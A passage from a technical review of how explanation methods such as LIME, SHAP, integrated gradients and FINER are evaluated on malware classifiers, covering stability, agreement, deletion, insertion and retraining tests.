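The team's third measure, effectiveness, is the share of verdicts that change when the top features are reversed. They included it because a tool whose output doesn't depend on the classifier, such as an edge detector, can be perfectly stable. LIME did best here too. For malware detection, LORE came second, ahead of SHAP. Its rules were unstable, changing from one forest to the next, but they often contained features that affected the verdict.

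These rankings are now mainly of historical interest because they apply to 2020 versions of the methods and to small tables of yes-or-no features. But the distinction between stability and effectiveness is still useful.

### Agreement between related methods

*SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2023) compared eight explanation methods on a neural network that detects malicious PDF files with 99.6 percent accuracy, using 135 features of their structure and metadata. The team listed each method's ten most important features and concluded that four methods based on gradients (how strongly the output responds to each input) gave similar rankings, while LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which perturb the input, gave very different ones.

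Their lists support this only in part. The table counts how many of the top ten features each method shares with integrated gradients.

| Method | Type | Features shared |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | Gradient | 10 |
| Gradient times input | Gradient | 8 |
| SHAP | Perturbation | 6 |
| GradientSHAP | Gradient | 3 |
| Plain gradient | Gradient | 1 |
| LIME | Perturbation | 1 |
| Occlusion | Perturbation | 1 |

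SHAP was closer to integrated gradients than two of the gradient methods were, probably because some methods take account of a feature's value and others don't. Suppose a classifier's score is 0.1 times the number of images plus 0.5 times the number of scripts, and a file has 20 images and no scripts. The plain gradient and gradient times input rank these features differently, but both rankings are correct because the methods measure different things. The plain gradient ranks scripts first because adding a script would raise the score more than adding an image. Gradient times input ranks images first because they contribute 2.0 to the score and scripts contribute nothing.

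DeepLIFT and integrated gradients reduce to the same formula when the model is linear and both methods use the same starting point. Their perfect agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods would be.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed the lists to a security expert with over ten years of experience. The expert would use only methods that ranked the average position of images in the file first, followed by the maximum and minimum positions, as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did. Neither method's list includes the number of JavaScript elements, which the team considers a key sign of a malicious PDF. LIME and the plain gradient both rank that feature highly. The expert's opinion is one person's judgment of how plausible the lists are. Finding out which list best describes the network would require changing the features and observing the network's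 output.

### Consistency of graph explanations

Newer studies have applied similar tests to graph neural networks, which can classify a program from a graph of its code blocks and the jumps between them. In *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025) trained one on graphs from 2,146 malicious and 510 benign programs, and it reached 94.7 percent accuracy. They then compared five explanation methods: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and three based on gradients.

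For each graph, the team made 20 slightly altered copies by removing about one percent of the blocks or jumps, plus a few more. They kept a copy only if the network's verdict stayed the same and its internal summary of the graph remained similar. Next they measured how far the output fell when they removed the highlighted part of the graph, and how far it fell when they kept only that part. If $F(G'_i)$ is one of these scores for copy $i$, its inconsistency is

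$$\Delta = \max_i F(G'_i) - \min_i F(G'_i)$$

The gradient methods scored best overall. Scores for removing the highlighted part varied little between copies, and scores for keeping only that part varied somewhat more.

Explanations can highlight entirely different code and still give a small $\Delta$. Suppose the explanation of one copy highlights code that encrypts files, and the explanation of another highlights code that contacts a server. If removing either part lowers the output by 0.6, $\Delta$ is zero. The team did not measure the overlap between the highlighted parts, which would have detected this, or compare those parts with the malware's known behaviour.

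The study shows that some ambiguity comes from how researchers turn attributions into a highlighted region. Taking the highest-scoring jumps often produces disconnected fragments, unlike the graphs the network was trained on. When Shokouhinejad and colleagues instead grew a single connected region from the highest-scoring jump, the network's accuracy on GNNExplainer's regions nearly doubled for most region sizes.

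RankFusion combines the rankings of the two best methods, which modestly improved the network's accuracy on the highlighted part. Where the rankings differ widely, it uses only the one from the more accurate method. An analyst who sees only the combined result won't know that the methods disagreed, so it would help to mark those jumps as disputed.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

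Fan and colleagues compared forests that differed by a few trees. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared different kinds of model, such as tree-based and linear ones, on 24 tabular datasets from outside malware research. The study used SHAP to rank the features for pairs of models that made identical predictions. In 35.4 percent of the comparisons, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5. The rankings agreed much more often when the two models were of the same kind.

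The disagreement may come from the models rather than from SHAP. A tree can learn that encryption matters only together with backup deletion, while a linear model has to give each feature a separate weight. Both may label every test file correctly, yet a faithful explanation of one would be wrong for the other. But the 35.4 percent may overstate the practical problem, because the correlation covers all features and falls even when only the unimportant ones change rank.

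*Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) links this kind of disagreement to diffuse explanations. It compared 15 pairs of classifiers, each over ten random seeds, on five datasets also unrelated to malware. On all five, classifiers agreed more about the top feature when importance was concentrated in a few features. When no feature dominates, classifiers can reach similar accuracy with different subsets of features. The study's measure counts a disagreement even when the classifiers pick two highly correlated features, so some of the differences may be trivial.

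With little extra work, an analyst can train a second kind of malware classifier on the same data and compare the explanations. If they differ, the original explanation may still be faithful to its classifier, but it describes one of several ways to label the files, so the analyst should not present it as the reason the files are malicious.

### Grouping features into functions

Running an explanation method more times or comparing more methods doesn't help when an analyst can't interpret the features. *FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an Android classifier that reads a program as a sequence of opcodes, the codes for basic processor operations. For one malicious app, the ten opcodes that LIME ranked most important were scattered across a sequence of 28,245. Opcodes such as "move" and "return" occur in almost every program and are not harmful in themselves.

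FINER's solution is to explain whole functions. An analyst supplies a tool that splits the program into functions, and methods such as LIME then switch entire functions off by replacing them with material from benign programs. For gradient methods, FINER adds up the absolute attributions $a_i$ of all the features in a function $g$:

$$A_g = \sum_{i \in g} |a_i|$$

Grouping features before explaining them gives a different result from explaining single features and grouping them later. He and colleagues also tried choosing the functions that contained the most highlighted features. On average, fewer than half of these functions matched FINER's, and removing them lowered the malware score less than removing FINER's did.

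FINER also combines several explanation methods and retrains the classifier so that its score depends more on the highlighted parts. The team tested the whole system on 13 files from three malware samples in which experts had marked the malicious functions. FINER ranked a random malicious function above a random harmless one 90 percent of the time on average, compared with 78 percent for DeepReflect and 68 percent for integrated gradients on the earlier classifier. In one of the three files with only one malicious function, FINER ranked that function 11th out of 107, so an analyst would have had to read ten harmless functions first.

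Five malware analysts all found highlighted functions more useful than highlighted opcodes. They also wanted to see how the functions were connected. This is good evidence that grouping makes explanations easier to use, but the accuracy gain could have come from several sources. Because FINER changes the classifier, its explanations describe the retrained version and can't resolve an ambiguity in the original.

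Grouping also hides information. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so a function with attributions of 0.4 and −0.4 scores 0.8 and outranks one with a single attribution of 0.5, even though the first function's attributions sum to zero. Summing favors long functions too, since a thousand opcodes with attributions of 0.001 add up to 1.0, while ten opcodes with attributions of 0.05 add up to 0.5.

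More seriously, grouping can disguise a proxy as a cause. Suppose a classifier relied on the push instructions behind Mohammed and Zhang's QQSV string, and those instructions came at the start of a function that encrypts files. A grouped explanation would highlight the encryption function, and the analyst would record a match with the true cause, although the classifier had used only a pattern left by the compiler. A grouped explanation should therefore let the analyst expand each function to see which features contributed, with their signs.

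Hashed features need a different remedy. Collections such as EMBER use a formula to assign many strings to a limited number of columns, or bins, so a bin has no single meaning. He and colleagues point out that an explanation cannot recover the information lost in this step. An analyst who still has the file can apply the formula to its strings again and list those that fall into the highlighted bin. If there are several, changing them one at a time would show which ones matter.

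### Whether stability counts as evidence

The argument for stability is simplest when the file and the classifier stay the same, because the classifier's reliance on each feature is then fixed. If a feature's attribution is 0.4 on one run and −0.1 on the next, at least one of the numbers is wrong. An analyst has no reason to trust either until more sampling makes the runs agree.

Stability is weak evidence that an explanation is right. Exact conditional SHAP involves no random sampling, so it repeats any mistake it makes, and Mohseni and colleagues proved that it can credit a feature the classifier ignores. A stable explanation can also be faithful to the classifier and still miss the true cause of the labels, as with the certificate bytes that kept appearing in Mohammed and Zhang's repeated runs.

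Instability doesn't always count against an explanation. If the classifier relies on redundant features, or if several causes are each sufficient for the verdict, different features can rank highest on different runs. Collecting the top features from many runs can show whether they fall into a few recurring sets. If each set is enough to keep the verdict when the others are removed, the sets are real alternatives. A method that produces a new set on every run, none of which affects the verdict, is probably producing noise.

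A low stability score is a reason to investigate, but a high one only rules out random error. Anyone reporting the score also has to state what changed between runs. Using a different random sample tests the explanation method, but retraining the classifier or altering the file may change what the method has to explain.

### Stability as a signal for analysts

*EGAMA-RC* (Nti, 2026) proposes using the stability of explanations to decide which files need a human analyst. The system would accept a verdict automatically if the evidence is strong and send doubtful files for review. It measures stability as the intersection over union of the top $k$ SHAP features before and after a small change to the file's features.

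The version Nti tested bases this decision on the classifier's confidence and on whether several classifiers agree. It records explanation stability for later inspection but does not yet use it. It automatically accepted the verdicts on 93 percent of 152,000 test samples, and 99.86 percent of those verdicts were correct. This is a good result for confidence and agreement, but the test did not measure whether explanation stability helps.

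In one of the study's attack tests, small, deliberate changes to the features reversed 12.5 percent of a neural network's predictions, while the average overlap of the top five features remained at 0.95. That average doesn't show whether changes in the top five would have exposed the reversed predictions. The overlap for the reversed files would have averaged 0.60 if every other file kept exactly the same top five, which is low enough to expose many of them. But if the overlap was about the same for all files, it would have exposed none. For the top ten features, the average overlap was 0.9875, so the reversed files must have averaged at least 0.90, and the longer lists could have given little warning of the reversals.

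A direct test would compare error rates between files with stable and unstable explanations but similar confidence scores. If the unstable group contained more errors, stability would be useful for deciding which files to send to analysts, even if the explanations were not faithful. The test should also count how many clearly malicious files are sent to analysts unnecessarily. These could include apps with several sufficient causes, whose explanations may change from run to run even though their labels are not in doubt.

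## Changing the highlighted features to see what the classifier relies on

An explanation can be stable and look right to an expert even if it highlights no feature the classifier relies on. The direct check is to change the highlighted features and run the classifier again. A deletion test removes them from the input and measures how much the original verdict weakens. An insertion test copies them into a file of the opposite class and checks whether the verdict flips.

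### Deletion and insertion tests in LEMNA

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, were among the first to run such tests on security classifiers. They wanted to know whether their explanation method, LEMNA, picks out the features that a neural network uses. One of their networks classifies PDF files from 135 yes-or-no features, such as whether a file contains JavaScript. For each file, the team took the features that LEMNA ranked highest and built three new inputs:

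1. For the deletion test, they set the highlighted features to zero and left the others alone.
2. For the insertion test, they picked a random file from the opposite class and gave it the explained file's values for the highlighted features.
3. For the synthetic test, they kept the highlighted features and filled in all the others at random.

They then counted how often the network still assigned the explained file's label. A good explanation should give a low rate in the deletion test and a high rate in the other two. Inserting the top five features flipped the label in 75 percent of the PDF tests. LIME did no better on these files than choosing features at random. The team also tested networks that find where functions start in compiled code. Deleting five bytes from sequences of up to 200 bytes removed the original label in at least 75 percent of cases.

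An insertion test can check whether a classifier relies on a feature's absence, but a deletion test cannot. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) examined a nearly identical PDF collection and found that certain features of the document's title were present in 69 percent of benign files but only 5 percent of malicious ones. A network could therefore treat their absence as evidence of malware. Deleting these features from a file that lacks them changes nothing because they are already zero, whereas an insertion test copies the zeros into a benign file.

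### Six explanation methods compared by deletion

Warnecke and colleagues ran deletion tests on six explanation methods and four security systems, including three malware detectors. They removed the highest-ranked features step by step and recorded the network's score for the class it had originally predicted:

$$\text{DA}_k(x) = f_c(x \mid x_1 = 0, \dots, x_k = 0)$$

Here $c$ is the original class, and $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the top $k$ features. With a good explanation, the score falls quickly as $k$ grows, so the area under the curve is small. For the detector that reads Android opcodes, the team replaced each highlighted instruction with one that does nothing. The table gives the areas for the three malware detectors.

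| Explanation method | Android app features | PDF features | Android opcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 |
| Plain gradient | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 |

Integrated gradients did best on all three. On the opcodes, only integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation found instructions whose removal substantially changed the classifier's output. LIME and LEMNA learned from only 500 altered copies of each program, and programs had up to 520,000 opcodes, so their failure there may be due more to the small sample than to the methods themselves.

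The PDF results contradict those of Guo and colleagues, who developed LEMNA and found that it clearly beat LIME. Here LEMNA did worse than LIME, on a network with the same 135 features. Warnecke and colleagues had rewritten LEMNA with three linear models instead of the original six, and they measured scores instead of labels. It isn't clear which difference matters. At the least, a deletion result applies only to one implementation with one set of settings.

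Deletion also works badly for benign verdicts. Warnecke and colleagues found that zeroing the features of a benign Android app usually leaves the verdict unchanged, because a few features can make an app look malicious while many indicate that it is harmless. A faithful explanation of a benign verdict could therefore fail a deletion test. Inserting malicious features one at a time is more informative for these verdicts.

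### Blacking out named sections of a file

*An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications* (de Jonge, 2026, Delft University of Technology) uses occlusion, the image version of deletion, and traces each highlighted region to the part of the file it came from. The classifier was ResNet-18, an image network, trained on grey-scale pictures of 10,010 files from 14 equally sized classes, 12 of malware and two of benign programs. It labelled 99.93 percent of the test files correctly.

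The heat maps came from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from the gradients in the network's last convolutional layer. De Jonge averaged each map over the rows of the picture, calculated which rows each named section of the file occupies, and averaged the section scores within each class. The occlusion test blacked out each class's top-ranked sections in every test file of that class.

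Blacking out SHAP's top-ranked section cut accuracy to 62.92 percent. Blacking out Grad-CAM's top section cut it to 76.96 percent, and blacking out its top two cut it to 38.55 percent. With three sections blacked out, accuracy was below 50 percent for SHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME, and at every step it fell further with each method than with randomly chosen sections. In the reverse test, blacking out the two lowest-ranked sections left accuracy above 99.8 percent, but blacking out Grad-CAM's bottom three cut it to 64.3 percent, lower than with randomly chosen sections. Grad-CAM was therefore better at finding important sections than at recognising unimportant ones. It took 35 seconds to process the whole test set, while SHAP and LIME each took about half an hour.

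In Windows files, all three methods ranked the same sections highest: .rdata (constants and text), .data (starting values of variables) and .eh_frame (tables for handling errors). The compiler generates .eh_frame, so de Jonge suspects that the network partly identifies the build tools. This is plausible, but the thesis doesn't report a separate result for blacking out .eh_frame.

The random baseline is also a little too easy to beat, because it matches the number of sections but not their size. A random draw will often pick sections of a few bytes. De Jonge found only a weak correlation between a section's size and its score (at most 0.125), but that figure covers every section and doesn't measure how much of the image the top three fill. Random regions of the same size would be a fairer comparison. Because the ranking is averaged over each class, the test cannot show whether the explanation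 of any single file is faithful.

Like Rietveldt's, this collection contained only disarmed malware. The highlighted sections may hold traces of the original programs, but the harmful behaviour was missing. Occlusion could therefore show that the network relied on a section, but no explanation of this network could have identified working harmful behaviour as the true cause of the labels.

### Altered inputs that match no working program

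A program with a blacked-out .rdata section would almost certainly crash. Deleting features from a table also produces unrealistic inputs, like the mixtures that Mohseni and colleagues criticise in interventional SHAP. Suppose an experimenter sets a ransomware file's encryption import to zero. A real program without that import would either fail to encrypt anything or carry its own encryption code, which would change its byte statistics. The altered list of features matches neither program. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) makes the same point about attacks, noting that no modification of a real program can reach certain parts of the feature space.

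Testing the classifier on an altered input still provides some information. If changing a feature's value changes the output, the classifier depends on that value, although the size of the output change may be arbitrary.

Rebuilding the file avoids impossible inputs if the new file works. In *Tarallo* (2025), a study of malware evasion, researchers inserted extra function calls into malware and ran the original and modified programs five times in a sandbox. Behaviour stayed the same in 89 percent of cases. Some of the differences may have come from ordinary variation between runs, so it helps to run the original more than once too.

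A rebuilt file usually differs from the original in several features. Adding debug information, for example, also makes the file longer and changes its headers, and any of these changes could change the verdict. The experimenter therefore needs a second rebuilt file, in which the same tool inserts meaningless data of the same length. If the verdict changes for the file with debug information but not for the second file, the classifier relies on the debug information.

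Rebuilding a program can also change its correct label. Ransomware with added debug information is still ransomware, so a sound classifier should still label it that way. But if someone removes the code that encrypts files and the program does no other harm, it is no longer malicious, and the label should change. A classifier that still labels it ransomware must be relying on something other than the encryption code.

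### Interchangeable features and an OR rule

Deletion can also miss features that the classifier uses. The table shows how three simple classifiers would respond to changes in the earlier app, which sends premium-rate messages and uploads the user's contacts. A 1 means malicious and a 0 means benign.

| Input | Messages OR contacts | Messages AND contacts | Messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original app | 1 | 1 | 1 |
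| Delete messages | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete contacts upload | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insert messages into a benign app | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Insert contacts upload into a benign app | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the OR rule, deleting either feature alone changes nothing. Someone who deletes one feature at a time would conclude that the classifier uses neither, when in fact it uses only those two. Deleting both reveals the reliance, and so does inserting either one into a benign app. Under the AND rule, inserting one feature at a time is misleading, because neither feature is enough without the other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives a similar example from lending, in which either of two faults in a loan application triggers a penalty. Correcting one fault leaves the penalty in place, so someone who tests one correction at a time would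 conclude that neither fault matters.

With $m$ interchangeable features, an experimenter can delete any $m-1$ of them without changing the label. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since 20 features have more than a million. An easier method is to group the features that record the same fact, such as all the signs of packing, and delete one group at a time. The malware score can also help when the label doesn't change. If the score falls from 0.99 to 0.97 after deleting one of two features and to 0.05 after deleting both, the small first drop is a hint that the classifier relies on the first feature.

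### Retraining without the highlighted features

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that much of the accuracy lost in a deletion test can come from the altered inputs being unfamiliar to the network. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in each picture with a constant value cut their photograph classifier's accuracy from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on the altered pictures reached 63.53 percent, so most of the information had survived. De Jonge did not retrain the Delft network, so unfamiliar inputs may also explain part of its collapse. Filling the sections with noise instead of black gave similar results, but noise is also unfamiliar to the network.

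Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They explain every training and test picture, replace the highest-ranked pixels with an average colour, train a network from scratch and measure its accuracy. They repeat the training five times to average out chance. A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better explanation. By this measure, three basic methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random rankings.

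Retraining produces a different network from the one the explanation describes. Suppose a malware classifier relies on missing debug information, and an experimenter removes that feature from every file and retrains. The new classifier may use certificate bytes instead and be just as accurate. The ROAR result would then count against an explanation that was right about the original classifier. Mohammed and Zhang saw this kind of shift when they changed the mix of packed and unpacked programs. Retraining shows whether the remaining data can still predict the labels, so the result mainly describes the data rather than the original classifier.

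*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that an explanation can improve its ROAR score while losing all its information about the classifier. In the paper's example, an input consists of two coin tosses, and the label copies the first. The classifier is equally likely to rely on either toss. If the explanation always names the toss in use, removing the named toss leaves the informative one in place half the time, and a retrained classifier can average 75 percent accuracy. If the explanation always names the first toss, whatever the classifier does, accuracy drops to 50 percent, so its ROAR score is better.

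The effect also appears with real pictures. Song and colleagues blurred the maps from various explanation methods, and the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the network. The shape of the deleted area seems to matter a great deal. On photographs of birds, a retrained classifier was 71 percent accurate after half of the pixels were deleted at random, but only 28 percent accurate after one random rectangle of the same total area was deleted. The equivalent risk for malware is that deleting a whole section or function will do more damage than deleting the same number of scattered bytes, even if the classifier relies on neither. Whole sections should therefore be compared with other whole sections of similar size.

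The table compares the three ways of changing a feature.

| Test | What a change in the result shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change the list of features | This classifier's output depends on those numbers | The list may describe no working program |
| Rebuild a working file | This classifier responds to a change that someone could really make | The rebuilding may alter other features |
| Retrain without the feature | A new classifier needs the feature to predict the labels | The new classifier may work differently from the original |

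Changing the list of features is the sensible first way to check an explanation because it takes little work and tests the classifier being explained. Rebuilding a sample of the files can then confirm the important results. Retraining is more useful for deciding whether to drop a proxy from the data.

### What an explanation claims

Even tests without technical faults can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* shows this with a four-feature model that gives an input a score of 20. Deleting the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table shows how three explanations of that score fare under three common criteria.

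| Attributions | Top two features | Squared error in predicting single deletions | Score lost by deleting the top two | Score lost by keeping only the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 14 | 19 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 15 | 13 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 19 | 14 |

A good explanation should predict changes in the classifier's score with little error. The score should fall a lot when the explanation's top features are removed and only a little when they alone are kept. Each of the three explanations does best on one criterion. The paper argues that this happens because each criterion tests a different claim, not because of measurement error. The claims are that the attributions predict changes in the score, that the verdict depends on the named features, and that those features are enough to support it. A list of features alone doesn't show which claim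 is being made, so the right test depends on how someone intends to use the explanation.

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should make claims that an experiment could refute. It also reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests only plausibility, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. The sample is small, but these practices are easy to recognise in malware research.

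Suppose an explanation highlights a ransomware file's encryption calls. If deleting the calls leaves the verdict unchanged, the verdict does not depend on them. If benign files are still classified as benign after the calls are inserted, the calls are not enough to trigger a malware verdict. An analyst who wants to know whether an attacker could escape detection by hiding the calls should use the deletion test, preferably with a rebuilt file. One who is worried about false alarms on backup software should use the insertion test. If the classifier flags files that have either these calls or some other feature, deleting the calls could leave the verdict unchanged even though inserting them into a benign file triggers a malware verdict, and both results would be correct.

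The claim that encryption makes the program malicious is about the program, so no change to the classifier's input can refute it.

### Agreement and reliance

The comparison between an explanation and the true cause has four basic outcomes:

| | Explanation names the true cause | Explanation names something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier relies on the true cause** | Earned agreement | Miss by the explanation method |
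| **Classifier relies on a proxy** | False reassurance | Proxy exposed |

Overlap scores measure whether an explanation names the true cause, but not whether the classifier relies on it, because precision, recall and IoU only compare the highlighted features with the known cause. Suppose two detectors each label 100 ransomware files, and the explanations name encryption in 70 files for each detector. Deleting the encryption features lowers the detector's score in 65 of those 70 files for the first detector, but in only five for the second. The overlap is the same, but an analyst should trust only the first detector to respond to encryption.

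When an explanation identifies the true cause, the experimenter should delete the features that carry it, both singly and as a group, and insert them into benign files. If the output changes, the classifier does rely on those features. If the output never changes, the explanation is probably wrong about what the classifier relies on, and the next step is to alter likely proxies, such as debug information, until the score changes. The explanation of the earlier classifier that used only debug information would fail this test, since conditional SHAP gave 40 percent of the credit to an encryption import that had no effect on the output.

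Warnecke and colleagues' opcode detector probably relied on the malicious code that explanations highlighted in the Android malware family GoldDream. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the same sequence of instructions in every GoldDream sample. The sequence belongs to code that intercepts text messages and phone calls and stores the information before sending it to a server. Deleting the top-ranked opcodes strongly lowered the detector's scores on average, but the team did not report a deletion test for the GoldDream sequence alone, which would have shown whether the detector relied on it.

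The pdfka case is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues used the benign control files to test whether the repeated call was specific to the malware, not whether the classifier relied on it. They therefore could not tell whether the explanation's agreement with the true cause reflected what the classifier relied on or was falsely reassuring.

When an explanation highlights features other than the true cause, the experimenter has to change the highlighted features and the features of the true cause separately. If only the highlighted features affect the classifier's output, the classifier relies on a proxy, which the explanation correctly identified. If the output changes only with the features of the true cause, the explanation method failed to identify what the classifier relies on. This is easier to check when the experimenter has planted the true cause.

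If both changes affect the output, the classifier relies on a mixture of features and the explanation is incomplete. For example, removing the signs of encryption might lower a malware score from 0.95 to 0.70, while adding debug information lowers it to 0.40. The classifier has learned something about ransomware, but an attacker who fills in the debug information would get past it. If neither has any effect, the explanation is probably wrong, and the experimenter still doesn't know what the classifier relies on.
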